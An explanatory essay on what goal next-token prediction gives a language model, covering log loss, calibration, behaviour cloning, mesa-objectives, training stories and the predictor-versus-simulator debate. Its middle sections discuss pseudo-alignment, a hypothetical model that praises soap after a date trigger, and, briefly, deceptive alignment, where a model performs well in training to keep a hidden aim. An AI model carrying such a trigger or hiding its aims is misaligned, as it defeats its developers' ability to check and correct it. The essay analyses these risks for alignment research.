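# Next-token prediction as imitation: what goal a language model's training gives it

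## The training loss and what "goal" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Chatbots and coding agents write everything by repeating these steps.

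People often describe a language model as "trying to predict the next token". This describes how engineers train the network, but it may not describe what the trained network aims at, if it aims at anything.

Developers train language models in two main phases. In pre-training, an optimisation algorithm runs the network over existing documents (web pages, code, books, papers) and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the document. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical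 recipe: pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens and some intermediate stages, then fine-tuning on example responses, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs are scored.

Pre-training uses far more data than post-training. For the open Olmo 3 models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to one. This ratio does not show which phase matters more for behaviour, but post-training always starts from the pre-trained model.

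### Where the loss is lowest

Pre-training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. Take a chunk of five tokens. As Sebastian Raschka explains, shifting the chunk by one position yields four predictions to score: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, while a mask keeps the later tokens out of the network's reach. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 on the actual token costs 0.693 nats, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.605, and a probability of zero would cost infinitely much. Averaged over the N predictions in a corpus, with q for the model's probabilities, the loss is

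L = −(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training a model to predict single tokens also trains it to model whole documents. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the tokens' log losses add up to minus the logarithm of the document's probability. Lowering that sum raises the probability the model gives the document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) remark in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, computation aside, the word-by-word format has no more statistical significance than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. They treat pre-training as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to text.

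Which distribution wins? Fix a context, and let p(t) be the share of cases in which token t follows it in the training distribution. The average log loss in that context is the cross-entropy, and it splits in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(t) log q(t) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) + Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can reduce it. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it in the usual way, as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from p with a code designed for q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible predictor gives each continuation exactly the probability with which it occurs.

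Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", 70% of documents say Canberra, which is correct, and 30% say Sydney. Suppose also that each city name is one token.

| Probability on Canberra / Sydney | Cost when the text says Canberra | Cost when the text says Sydney | Average cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
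| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The model that reproduces the documents' split has a loss of 0.61 nats, which is the entropy of the data. The model that is nearly certain of the truth has a loss of 1.39 nats, which is worse than a coin toss would get. The extra 0.78 is its divergence from the text. Its loss is high because of the 30% of documents where it gave almost no probability to what the author wrote, which log loss penalizes heavily. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls log loss a coverage metric because a low score requires the model to cover as much of the reference distribution as it can, including the mistaken parts.

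In real corpora, a short prefix such as "The United" recurs constantly with different continuations. For such prefixes, *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (Sathe and Sarawagi, 2024) states that at convergence the model's probability for a token should equal the fraction of the prefix's occurrences that the token follows. But a prefix of several hundred tokens will usually occur once. The corpus then provides a single continuation instead of a frequency to copy, and a useful model has to generalise from similar contexts. The meaning of p in such cases, and therefore the exact objective, is open to dispute.

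### Matching text and being right

The loss measures how well the model predicts its training documents, regardless of whether they are true. A base model picks up so much accurate information because those documents are often accurate. Where they contain errors, learning to predict them more closely can make the model's answers less accurate.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have high likelihood under the training distribution. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly and tested models of the time on them, including several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model avoided falsehood on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.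 The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models fit the training text more closely. Some failures may come from odd phrasing, since the researchers had tuned many of the questions against GPT-3 itself. But the larger models did better than the smaller ones on control questions that had the same syntax and didn't probe a misconception, so imitation seems to explain a large part of the result. These models are long obsolete, and the result is evidence about what text prediction teaches rather than how a current assistant answers.

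Models trained to predict text also produce falsehoods that appear in no document. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. They argue that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A model that matched p perfectly would avoid these errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. A realistic model has learned that a date belongs in the slot but not which date.

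Kalai and colleagues argue that real base models, even if they fall short of the optimum, should at least be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. Suppose a model puts too much total probability on the responses it rates as likely. Scaling those probabilities down by one factor and renormalising would lower the loss, so a network flexible enough to make this adjustment should not keep the discrepancy after training. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families and found nearly all the base models well calibrated when they answered directly, without reasoning first. It also found that post-training could break this calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise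 reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even where accuracy improves.

The calibration results fit the account of the loss, but they don't prove that trained networks reach its minimum. Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with the correct answers, not with the shares of documents that give each answer, so a model that matched those shares perfectly would look underconfident on the Canberra question. A model can also pass a calibration test without resembling the data. Kalai and colleagues point out that a uniform distribution over all strings passes theirs.

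### Imitation with many demonstrators

In behaviour cloning, a method used in robotics and self-driving cars, researchers record what a demonstrator did in each situation and train a system to do the same. A driving system trained this way learns to turn the wheel where the human turned it, but the training doesn't score whether the car reaches its destination.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning with log loss. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the effect of the action is to append that token to the text. The behaviour-cloning objective then matches the pre-training objective term for term. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives the same equivalence. "Imitation" is therefore a literal description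 of the training procedure.

Rohatgi and colleagues restate a guarantee that applies to any measure of quality between 0 and 1, such as the coherence of an essay or the correctness of a program. If the network can represent the true distribution of text, the average quality of what it generates falls short of the demonstrators' average by no more than the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. This distance shrinks as the data grow. Applying the same bound to one minus the quality shows that the model's average can't exceed the demonstrators' by more than this distance either. The ideal imitator is therefore about as good as its sources on every such measure, and training needs no information about any of them. The result does not cover networks whose capacity is too limited to represent the true distribution.

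Web text has many authors, so a model trained to imitate it may not behave like any one of them. In the Canberra example, perhaps seven in ten authors always write Canberra and the other three always write Sydney. The 70/30 split would then describe the authors as a group, not any one author's uncertainty. A model that reproduces the split would behave like none of them, at least until the context gives evidence about which kind of author is writing.

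### Three things called a goal

None of this settles what the trained model's goal is, partly because "goal" has at least three meanings. It can mean the training objective, here the average log loss. It can mean an aim that the network represents internally and that steers its output. Or it can mean the effective goal, the aim that best summarises and predicts what the model does in a given context, whatever happens inside the network.

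The distinctions come, with some changes, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in the bottle but does not itself optimise for anything. Training may likewise produce a network that scores well on the training objective without searching for good outcomes. If the network does search, the criterion it uses, which the paper calls the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to head for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes cannot show which, but its behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red furniture would. A represented aim, as the term is used here, requires less than a mesa-objective.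 The network need only encode some future outcome and have that encoding shape the tokens leading up to it.

A rhyming prompt can show how the three differ. Suppose a model is given a line of verse that ends in "grab it" and asked for the next line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes what earlier researchers saw when they gave a variant of this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of its line. Without intervention, the model ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

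The effective goal was the same in both runs: finish the couplet with a line that rhymes. The represented aim moved from one word to another. The pre-training objective mentions neither rhymes nor rabbits, and it would have been the same average over trillions of tokens had nobody ever typed the prompt. (Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training too, which adds objectives of its own, though presumably none about this couplet.)

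A model may also produce a rhyme without planning it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in small open models, over 8,640 composed lines. It found no plan for the rhyme at the line break, and interventions there did not change which rhyme the models chose. The models selected the rhyming word only as they wrote it. The finished couplet suggests the same effective goal whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it.

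Model size may explain the difference between these results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that intervening at the end of the first line could change the rhyme in Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, but it found no sign that the words in between prepared for the new rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the coming rhyme at the line break mainly in larger models, though a network does not always use the information that researchers can read out of it. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports implicit planning in 23 open models from 1 billion parameters upwards. *Planning or Improvisation?* also acknowledges that its tools may miss more abstract plans. For now, researchers have to determine model by model whether a network represents an aim, and their methods do not always agree.

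The idea of an effective goal owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, a method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and assuming it will act accordingly. He applied the method to people, chess computers and even thermostats. In the abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts any system whose behavior the method predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

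Dennett went further and held that a system really does have beliefs if this method predicts it reliably across a wide range of behaviour. The method can be useful even without that claim. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), for example, concludes from a set of decision problems that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models. Goals, however, can be attributed too easily. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has a goal in the behavioural sense, which is to do whatever the brick does, but this description is useless. An effective goal has to predict something that a record of past outputs would not. "Finish the couplet with a rhyme" meets this test for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it implies that if the model is kept from using "rabbit", it will look for another word that rhymes with "grab it".

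## Which text the model is trained to continue

We can calculate the log loss only when we know the next token. Most prompts that people give a language model are new, so they have no existing continuation to compare with the model's output. Defining what the model should do with them therefore requires extending the objective beyond the training documents. Researchers have done this in several ways, which all give the same objective on the training documents but differ on new prompts.

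### Four statements of the objective

GPT-3 learned mostly from web text that OpenAI had collected up to 2019. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have discussed at least four statements of its objective. From broad to narrow, they are:

- Any text: predict the next word.
- 2019 web text: predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical of the internet in 2019.
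- Weighted dataset: predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the dataset D that OpenAI assembled, with the weights OpenAI gave to its parts.
- Text seen: predict the next word, supposing that the text is a draw from the samples that GPT-3 actually received.

The last two differ because developers rarely train a model on each document in a dataset exactly once. They may go over an encyclopaedia several times and stop before the end of a web crawl, in which case D contains documents the model was never trained on.

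All four statements fit the training. At each step, the optimiser scored GPT-3 on predicting the next token in a document. That document was a piece of text, typical enough of the internet in 2019, drawn from D, and seen by the model. A prediction gets the same score under all four statements, so the training loss cannot show which of them is correct.

Different readings of the objective imply different best predictions for a prompt such as "BERLIN, 3 March 2031. The German chancellor,". Angela Merkel was chancellor when the training data ended in 2019. If the objective covers any text, the prompt is a real news report from 2031, and the best prediction is a forecast of who will be chancellor then. A forecaster in 2019 would spread the probability over many politicians and give very little to Merkel, who would be 76.

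If the text comes from the internet of 2019, it can't be a real report from 2031. It could be fiction, a scenario exercise, or a report from 2013 in which somebody swapped two digits. Suppose that half of such pages are misprints, 40% are fiction and 10% are scenarios, and that Merkel's name comes next in 95%, 5% and 10% of them respectively. (These figures are invented.) Her probability is then

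0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.51

With the weighted dataset, the answer depends on how the developers built it. If they filtered out pages with errors and gave novels extra weight, the mix might be 10% misprints, 85% fiction and 5% scenarios. That would lower the probability of "Merkel" to 14%, even though the web and the loss function are the same.

| Statement of the objective | What the 2031 report is taken to be | Probability of Merkel |
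|---|---|---|
| Any text | A real report from 2031 | Close to zero |
| 2019 web text | A misprint, a story or a scenario | 51% |
| Weighted dataset | The same, in the developers' proportions | 14% |
| Text seen | Nothing, since no sample began this way | Undefined |

The 14% figure depends on treating D as a sample from a larger population of similar pages. D is strictly a finite set of documents and probably contains no page with this opening either, in which case the weighted dataset doesn't determine a percentage.

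Even very broad definitions can run into this problem. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the target as the probability distribution of a passage drawn at random from all the text produced in a language, so that the probability of a word sequence is its relative frequency among all passages of the same length. This covers far more text than any dataset, but if nobody has ever written a particular prompt, its frequency is zero, and the probability of the next word is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Counting text that people have yet to write would include the 2031 report, but then nobody could have known the target in 2019.

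### Failure without a standard

The choice between these statements matters for the AI safety question of whether a model that predicts text well in training can turn out to pursue something else later. The paper on learned optimisation by Hubinger and colleagues, which supplied the three meanings of "goal", needs a standard to answer this question. It calls the training objective the "base objective", meaning the criterion by which the training process selects among possible systems.

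Pseudo-alignment is their term for a mismatch that training doesn't reveal. The mesa-objective, the criterion that the trained model uses, produces good performance on the base objective in the training environment and bad performance on it elsewhere. So the base objective has to apply outside training as well.

In the maze example, if the reward comes from a few lines of code that check whether the agent has reached a door, the same code will work in a maze with blue doors, and an agent that heads for red furniture there will get a low score. The log loss can't be computed for a new prompt, because it requires the token that actually came next, and a new prompt doesn't have one.

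Suppose a model predicts all its training text very well, but writes praise for a brand of soap whenever a prompt carries a date after 2030. Most people would call this a serious fault. If the objective covers any text, the behaviour is a fault because real reports from 2031 will rarely be about soap, so the model will have a high loss on them. If the objective covers only the text seen in training, the soap praise incurs no loss. This definition has the odd result of making pseudo-alignment impossible. Statements of the objective that stay closest to what the developers did leave the most behaviour unjudged.

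Reinforcement learning has a milder version of the problem. Its usual base objective is expected return, the average total reward, which is defined only for a given distribution of environments. After training ends, there may also be no rewards to average, but the reward function usually still exists and someone could run it.

### Three ways to respond

One response is to accept the gap. If a text was not in the training data, the model received no training signal on it, and we can only ask what signal it would have received if the developers had trained it on that text. This is hard to dispute, but the answer depends on which continuation is used to score the model's prediction. A journalist in 2031 and a novelist in 2019 would write different continuations, and choosing between them means choosing between the statements of the objective again.

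Another option is to keep the term "base objective" and admit that it is vague. One would list the reasonable interpretations and call a model misaligned only if it departs from all of them. The soap model fails under every interpretation that settles the case. A model that names Merkel with 51% confidence fails under one and succeeds under another, so it would be a borderline case. The vagueness can also be a reason for caution. Anyone who assumes that a model acquires the goal it was trained for has to say which goal that was. If several goals fit the training data equally well, the model might have acquired any of them, or none.

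In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, Evan Hubinger instead proposes that developers set out a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes, as concretely as possible, the kind of algorithm the developers want the model to run and why that algorithm would be safe for its intended use. The training rationale gives reasons to expect that training will produce such a model rather than another with the same training loss. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* summarises the post.

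On this approach, the soap model is a failure because nobody's training goal includes it, whatever the log loss would have been on prompts from the 2030s. The approach also suits language models because developers usually want a system that has learned to write, translate or answer questions, and they minimise cross-entropy in the hope of getting one. They seldom want a system that cares about cross-entropy itself, so showing that a model does not care about its loss would tell them little about whether they got what they wanted.

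The main worry about training stories is that they are easy to tell. A fixed base objective is written down, so critics can compare it with what people value and point to the differences. If developers instead describe what they meant, they could deflect such criticism by replying that the model will do the sensible thing. Defenders answer that people already rely on stories of this kind and that it is better to have them in the open. That seems fair, provided people scrutinize the rationale as closely as the goal. Only the rationale, if it is sound, gives evidence about what goal the model got from training, because the training goal just describes what the developers hoped for.

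### What decides the continuation

A real network still returns probabilities for the 2031 prompt, even if the objective, narrowly stated, doesn't specify any. These probabilities come from how the network generalises, which depends on its architecture, the optimisation algorithm and the data.

Counts of past continuations run out long before a prefix reaches several hundred tokens. As Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, point out, a given sequence of r tokens appears on average T/Wʳ times in a text of T tokens with a vocabulary of W. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and the 7.1 trillion tokens of the Instella recipe, this comes to one appearance for every 18 possible sequences of three tokens. (Real text is much less evenly spread, so common phrases appear far more often than this.)

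To do better, a learner has to assume that text has structure. Kong and colleagues assume that two hidden functions determine the next token. The first is the same for all documents and captures short-range regularities. After "Yesterday, the weather was", for example, "nice" or "bad" is more likely than "cat", whatever the document is about. The second function changes from document to document. In a story about friends who meet in a bar and order something, it raises the probability of "beer" and "wine", even if "bar" appeared many sentences earlier. A learner can use all its documents to estimate the first function, but only the current document to estimate the second. Kong and colleagues also assume that words with similar meanings have nearby representations, so the learner can apply what it learns about one word to similar words.

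Without assumptions of this kind about the document-specific part, they note, no method could converge on the right probabilities faster than counting does, however many documents it had. With these assumptions, they prove a bound on the error of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The bound depends on the size of the network, the vocabulary, the number of documents and their length. Their setting is simpler than real pre-training, since they score only the last token of each document and say that their model of text isn't meant for generating any. In this setting, the generalisation comes from a match between the structure of text and what a transformer can easily represent.

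Their guarantee covers only test documents drawn from the same distribution as the training documents. There is good practical evidence that models generalise to such documents. Developers commonly train on most documents only once, so the model is scored on each before it has learned from it, and the loss still becomes low. A genuine news report from 2031 doesn't come from that distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

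Even a prompt that is possible under the training distribution can be too rare to affect the loss much. Suppose one document in a hundred million has a dateline like the one from Berlin, and two continuations of it are equally likely. A model that gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% is badly wrong there, with a divergence of 0.51 nats, but this raises its average loss per document by only about five billionths of a nat. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct the error directly. If the model does get the probabilities right, it is because something it learned from more common documents carries over.

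The soap model's training loss is as low as an ordinary model's, so the loss cannot rule it out. The usual argument against it is that praising soap after 2030 takes extra machinery, which training would not produce because it never improved a prediction. This argument is plausible for an arbitrary quirk but weaker for a habit that helps with common documents and then extends to rare ones in a way nobody wanted. It may not apply to deceptive alignment, where a model performs well in training in order to preserve a different aim.

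Some researchers conclude that the objective explains less about a trained model than the dataset does. The same network, trained to predict the next token with the log loss, writes chess moves if its data is chess records and recipes if its data is recipes. This conclusion goes a little far if it suggests that the loss is interchangeable with any other, because the log loss makes the model reproduce the spread of continuations instead of picking the most common one. But the data and the form of generalisation mostly determine which continuations those are.

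### A distribution over text, or a camera

If generalisation settles what happens on new prompts, a developer who writes a training story has to say which generalisation would be right. A modest training goal is that the model should represent a distribution over text and continue each prompt by ordinary conditional probability. This is easier to specify than truthfulness or helpfulness, and it doesn't require the model to have any stake in the effects of its output. But no finite amount of text determines the whole distribution. For example, the training data don't contain a distribution over what a well-known blogger would write next month or in five years, even if a reasonable one seems to exist. The goal as stated therefore relies on the model to extrapolate sensibly.

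It also leaves the date of the Berlin report ambiguous. If the date is part of the prompt's text, a page dated 2031 could have been written in 2031 or by someone in 2019 writing fiction. One suggested remedy is to supply the date separately, as a trusted label that the developers attach to every training document. The model would learn from the data that the labels are reliable, so a label of 2031 would rule out an author writing in 2019. It is unclear whether the model would extrapolate well to a label later than any it had seen.

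*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and others, 2023) gives a more ambitious account. A dataset is a record of the world made by some process, such as a program that visited web pages at certain times and kept some of them. The paper treats this process as a camera. On this account, the model has learned something about both the world and the camera, and it predicts what the camera would record. A prompt gives the model part of the recording, and the model has to infer what the rest would look like.

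The two pictures agree for ordinary prompts, since a distribution over recorded text is a distribution over text. They differ for prompts that resemble no earlier document. A bare distribution has to be extended to cover such prompts, and that picture doesn't specify how. In the camera picture, the extension depends on facts about the world. The Berlin prompt at least becomes a question with an answer, namely what the crawler would find on such a page, given the information the model has about German politics and how news sites work.

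The camera comparison turns the question of which text the model is trained to continue into two questions, when the recording was made and what the process kept. A crawler that stopped in 2019 could have found only the misprint, the story or the scenario, while one that kept running until 2031 could have found the real report. Training data that end in 2019 fit both crawlers equally well, because both recorded the same pages up to that point. The developers' weights are also part of the camera, so the difference between 51% and 14% becomes a difference between two filters. The comparison is therefore better at showing that the four statements leave these questions open than at answering them.

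This picture also involves a stronger claim about the inside of the network. A model could match the distribution of text very well using regularities in the text alone, with no separable representation of a world or of a crawler. The loss does not distinguish these cases, so evidence for the picture has to come from how a model responds to unusual prompts or from inspecting its internals. The Berlin prompt could serve as a small behavioural test. If a base model with data up to 2019 gives Merkel nearly the same probability for 2031 as for 2013, it is ignoring the date or treating it as a misprint, and one would not expect either from a camera that kept running.

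### What the text leaves out

A more radical objection applies to all prompts. What people write depends on circumstances that don't appear in the text, such as their intentions, what they have just seen and whom they are addressing. One could argue that next-token prediction is well-founded only when the text is a sufficient statistic for those circumstances, meaning that it contains all the information about them that bears on what comes next. Otherwise, on this view, a predictor must guess at something its input does not determine, and there is no correct distribution for it to learn.

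Take film reviews that begin "What a brilliant film. I". Suppose that 80% of the reviewers are sincere and 20% are sarcastic, and that the next word is "slept" for 10% of the sincere ones and 80% of the sarcastic ones. The opening doesn't reveal the intention, so it isn't a sufficient statistic for it. The share of reviews that continue with "slept" is still perfectly definite:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24

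A predictor that sees only the text gets its lowest average loss by giving "slept" a probability of 24%. If all other reviews continue with "cried", that loss is 0.55 nats. A predictor that could also see the reviewer's intention would get 0.36 nats. Not knowing the intention therefore adds 0.19 nats, which makes the task harder but leaves it well defined.

The same reasoning applies to hidden sources in general. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) considers sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. If the predictor knew the current hidden state, the earlier tokens would add nothing to its prediction of the next one. Because it can't observe that state, it predicts best by computing a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and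 using those probabilities to weight the tokens each state tends to emit. In the film example, the belief state is 80% sincere and 20% sarcastic, and after the word "slept" it becomes one third sincere and two thirds sarcastic.

Whether the text is sufficient therefore depends on what it is supposed to be sufficient for. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls a summary of the past "predictive sufficient" if the probabilities of the next token are a function of it, and specifies that this means the next token, not the whole future. The complete context always meets this standard, since those probabilities are by definition conditional on it. If the objection is that the text must reveal the author's intention, it sets a much stricter standard than prediction requires.

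These results don't fully answer the objection, because they assume a fixed joint distribution of sources and text. Suppose there is a second world in which every reviewer is sincere and 24% of them fall asleep during films they consider brilliant. After the opening above, this world produces exactly the same reviews as the first. Suppose the model is then given the prompt "The following review is sincere. What a brilliant film. I". The correct probability of "slept" is 10% in the world with sarcasm and 24% in the world without it. The unseen intention causes the same problem as the unseen date. If nothing in the training data separates the two worlds, two models can have identical training losses and give different answers to this prompt, and the data don't show which is right.

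How often this happens with real text is harder to say. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) asks what any system could infer about speakers' intended meanings, however much text it observes. It discusses Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that intercepts every message two people send over an undersea cable but never sees the world they talk about. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't learn what the messages mean. Web text gives a model more evidence than a single review opening would, though. Reviews come with star ratings, readers complain that they didn't understand a joke, and people explain at length what they meant. Each of these makes it possible to tell apart some pairs of worlds that were indistinguishable without it. The paper also notes that the most capable language models no longer train on text alone.

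Next-token prediction can have a well-defined target on the training distribution even when the sufficiency condition fails, so the condition is too strong a test for that. It is more useful as a warning about prompts that state or change a circumstance the training text didn't record. The model's answer to such a prompt depends on which explanation of how the sources produced the text it has learned, and several explanations may fit the same text.

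## Whether predicting text demands more than imitating its authors

The bound of Rohatgi and colleagues implies that a model that matched its training distribution exactly would write, on average, as well as the people who wrote the text. The bound concerns only the quality of the finished text, so such a model may still need abilities those people lacked. An author often knows things before writing that a model has to work out from the page, and working them out can be much harder than writing them down.

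Alignment researchers debating this question have called a language model an imitator, a predictor, or a simulator. "Imitator" suggests that the model copies what people do and is about as able as they are. "Predictor" suggests that it has to work out what they will do, which could take more ability than they have. "Simulator" suggests that it has learned the rules by which text unfolds and can apply them to situations nobody has written about.

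### Harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment theory, makes the case for "predictor" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where "GPTs" means language models of the kind OpenAI makes. He asks whether predicting all the text on the internet requires more intelligence than the people who wrote it had.

Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have 300 digits each, no publicly known method could do this on existing computers. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 300-digit primes would have a loss of about 680 nats on the first factor. A model that could factor the number would lose at most 0.69, for not knowing which prime the author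 put first. (Had the author written the primes before the product, the model would only need to multiply.)

Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to factor such numbers. He uses the example to show that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whoever produced the text. Although the author had much less work to do, the author's list is always correct and the ideal model's continuation would be too, so the bound on quality still holds.

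Yudkowsky makes the same point with hash functions, which turn a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a page gives the code and then the text, predicting the text means reversing the hash. He contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates samples and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The generator could pick any text, compute its code and present the code followed by the text, and even a discriminator that checked hashes would accept the pair. Prediction is harder because the predictor has to give high probability to a text that somebody else chose. Likewise, anyone can make up a nonsense word, but giving 20% probability to the word that a particular person is about to make up would take extraordinary knowledge of that person.

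The results section of a scientific paper is also easier to write than to predict, because the researchers have seen the results. More intelligence helps the predictor only up to a point, because the opening of a paper may not determine its results. In that case, even the best possible predictor would have a loss equal to the remaining entropy. Factoring a product has no such limit, since the digits determine the factors and the only obstacle is computation. Time also matters, because an author may spend hours on a paragraph, whereas the network must compute each token's probabilities in a fixed number of layers.

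Yudkowsky's last main case is human error. If a pupil has forgotten to carry in every sum so far, a good predictor would continue the homework with 27 + 35 = 52, even if it can add correctly. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who reproduces her character's mistakes without being equally prone to them. He concludes that the GPTs' training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do.

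### Simulators and simulacra

The pseudonymous alignment researcher janus proposed the name "simulator" in 2022. A passage from janus in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defines the simulation objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". Under this objective, the model should treat the training distribution as its starting belief about text, take the prompt as evidence, and give each continuation the probability that follows by Bayes' rule. The strict version excludes GANs because it requires a proper scoring rule for each step, meaning a score, such as log loss, that a forecaster can optimise only by reporting the true probabilities.

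The pre-training objective is to predict the next token in the training documents, but janus emphasises what one can do with the resulting model. A program can generate a story or an argument by repeatedly applying the model's next-token probabilities as a transition rule. janus calls this rule the simulator, and calls the characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra. janus compares the rule to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we don't attribute the failure to the laws of physics, although they governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, a language model's wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt set up, and the same network may answer correctly after a different prompt.

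janus's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. It adapts the older orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, and adds the assumption that agents can be predicted. A strong predictor can write the moves of a poor chess player or the plans of an incompetent spy. A weak predictor can't write those of a grandmaster. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a given network simulates every such agent well.

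janus agrees that pre-training is behaviour cloning in the literal sense, but considers the category too small. People usually take behaviour cloning to mean copying a single demonstrator. One could extend it to many demonstrators and let the prompt select among them, but most prompts that produce sensible text never occurred in the training data. Because words combine freely, a prompt can describe a person and a room that have never existed, and the model can continue from there. The selection also changes as the model writes, since every token alters the context.

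Cloning also suggests that a copy can be no more skilled than its demonstrators. janus cites the Decision Transformer as a counterexample. This model learns from recorded sequences of actions and their outcomes, and can then be prompted to continue a sequence towards a good outcome. janus says it matched the best results in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded behaviour, even though it was trained on random trajectories. Such data can show which actions lead to which outcomes even if no trajectory is consistently good.

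"Predictor" and "simulator" are compatible descriptions. One commenter noted that people use "GPT" both for the network, which predicts by returning probabilities, and for the process of sampling from it repeatedly, which simulates. Another commenter defended "imitator" as the most useful name in practice. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't help someone guess whether it can write code for an obscure variant of an algorithm, but thinking of it as an imitator suggests that it will probably fail, because the web contains little code of that kind.

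### From a hard task to an able model

Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, agreed that human ability is not a ceiling for predicting text, but replied that Yudkowsky's argument contains an invalid step. Kulveit thinks it makes no sense to call predicting text harder than being a human. Human brains also make predictions, including about their sensory input, and perfectly predicting what will reach a person's retina is as unbounded a task as predicting the internet. For example, a physicist looking for a new particle needs a model of what comes out of a huge number of collisions.

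Comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done, and even then it may be impossible to rank them. GPT-4 predicts web text better than people can but cannot do everything a typical human does. Kulveit adds that a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, which implies very little about how phones and people compare in general.

He also objects that real systems have limited resources. A network's training favours whatever lowers the average loss most for the parameters and computation available. If a pupil makes a systematic error, the way to predict it that uses the fewest resources may be to run the same faulty procedure, which is imitation. A random slip may not be worth predicting. The same is true of the list of primes if such puzzles are, like the Berlin dateline, too rare to affect the average loss much.

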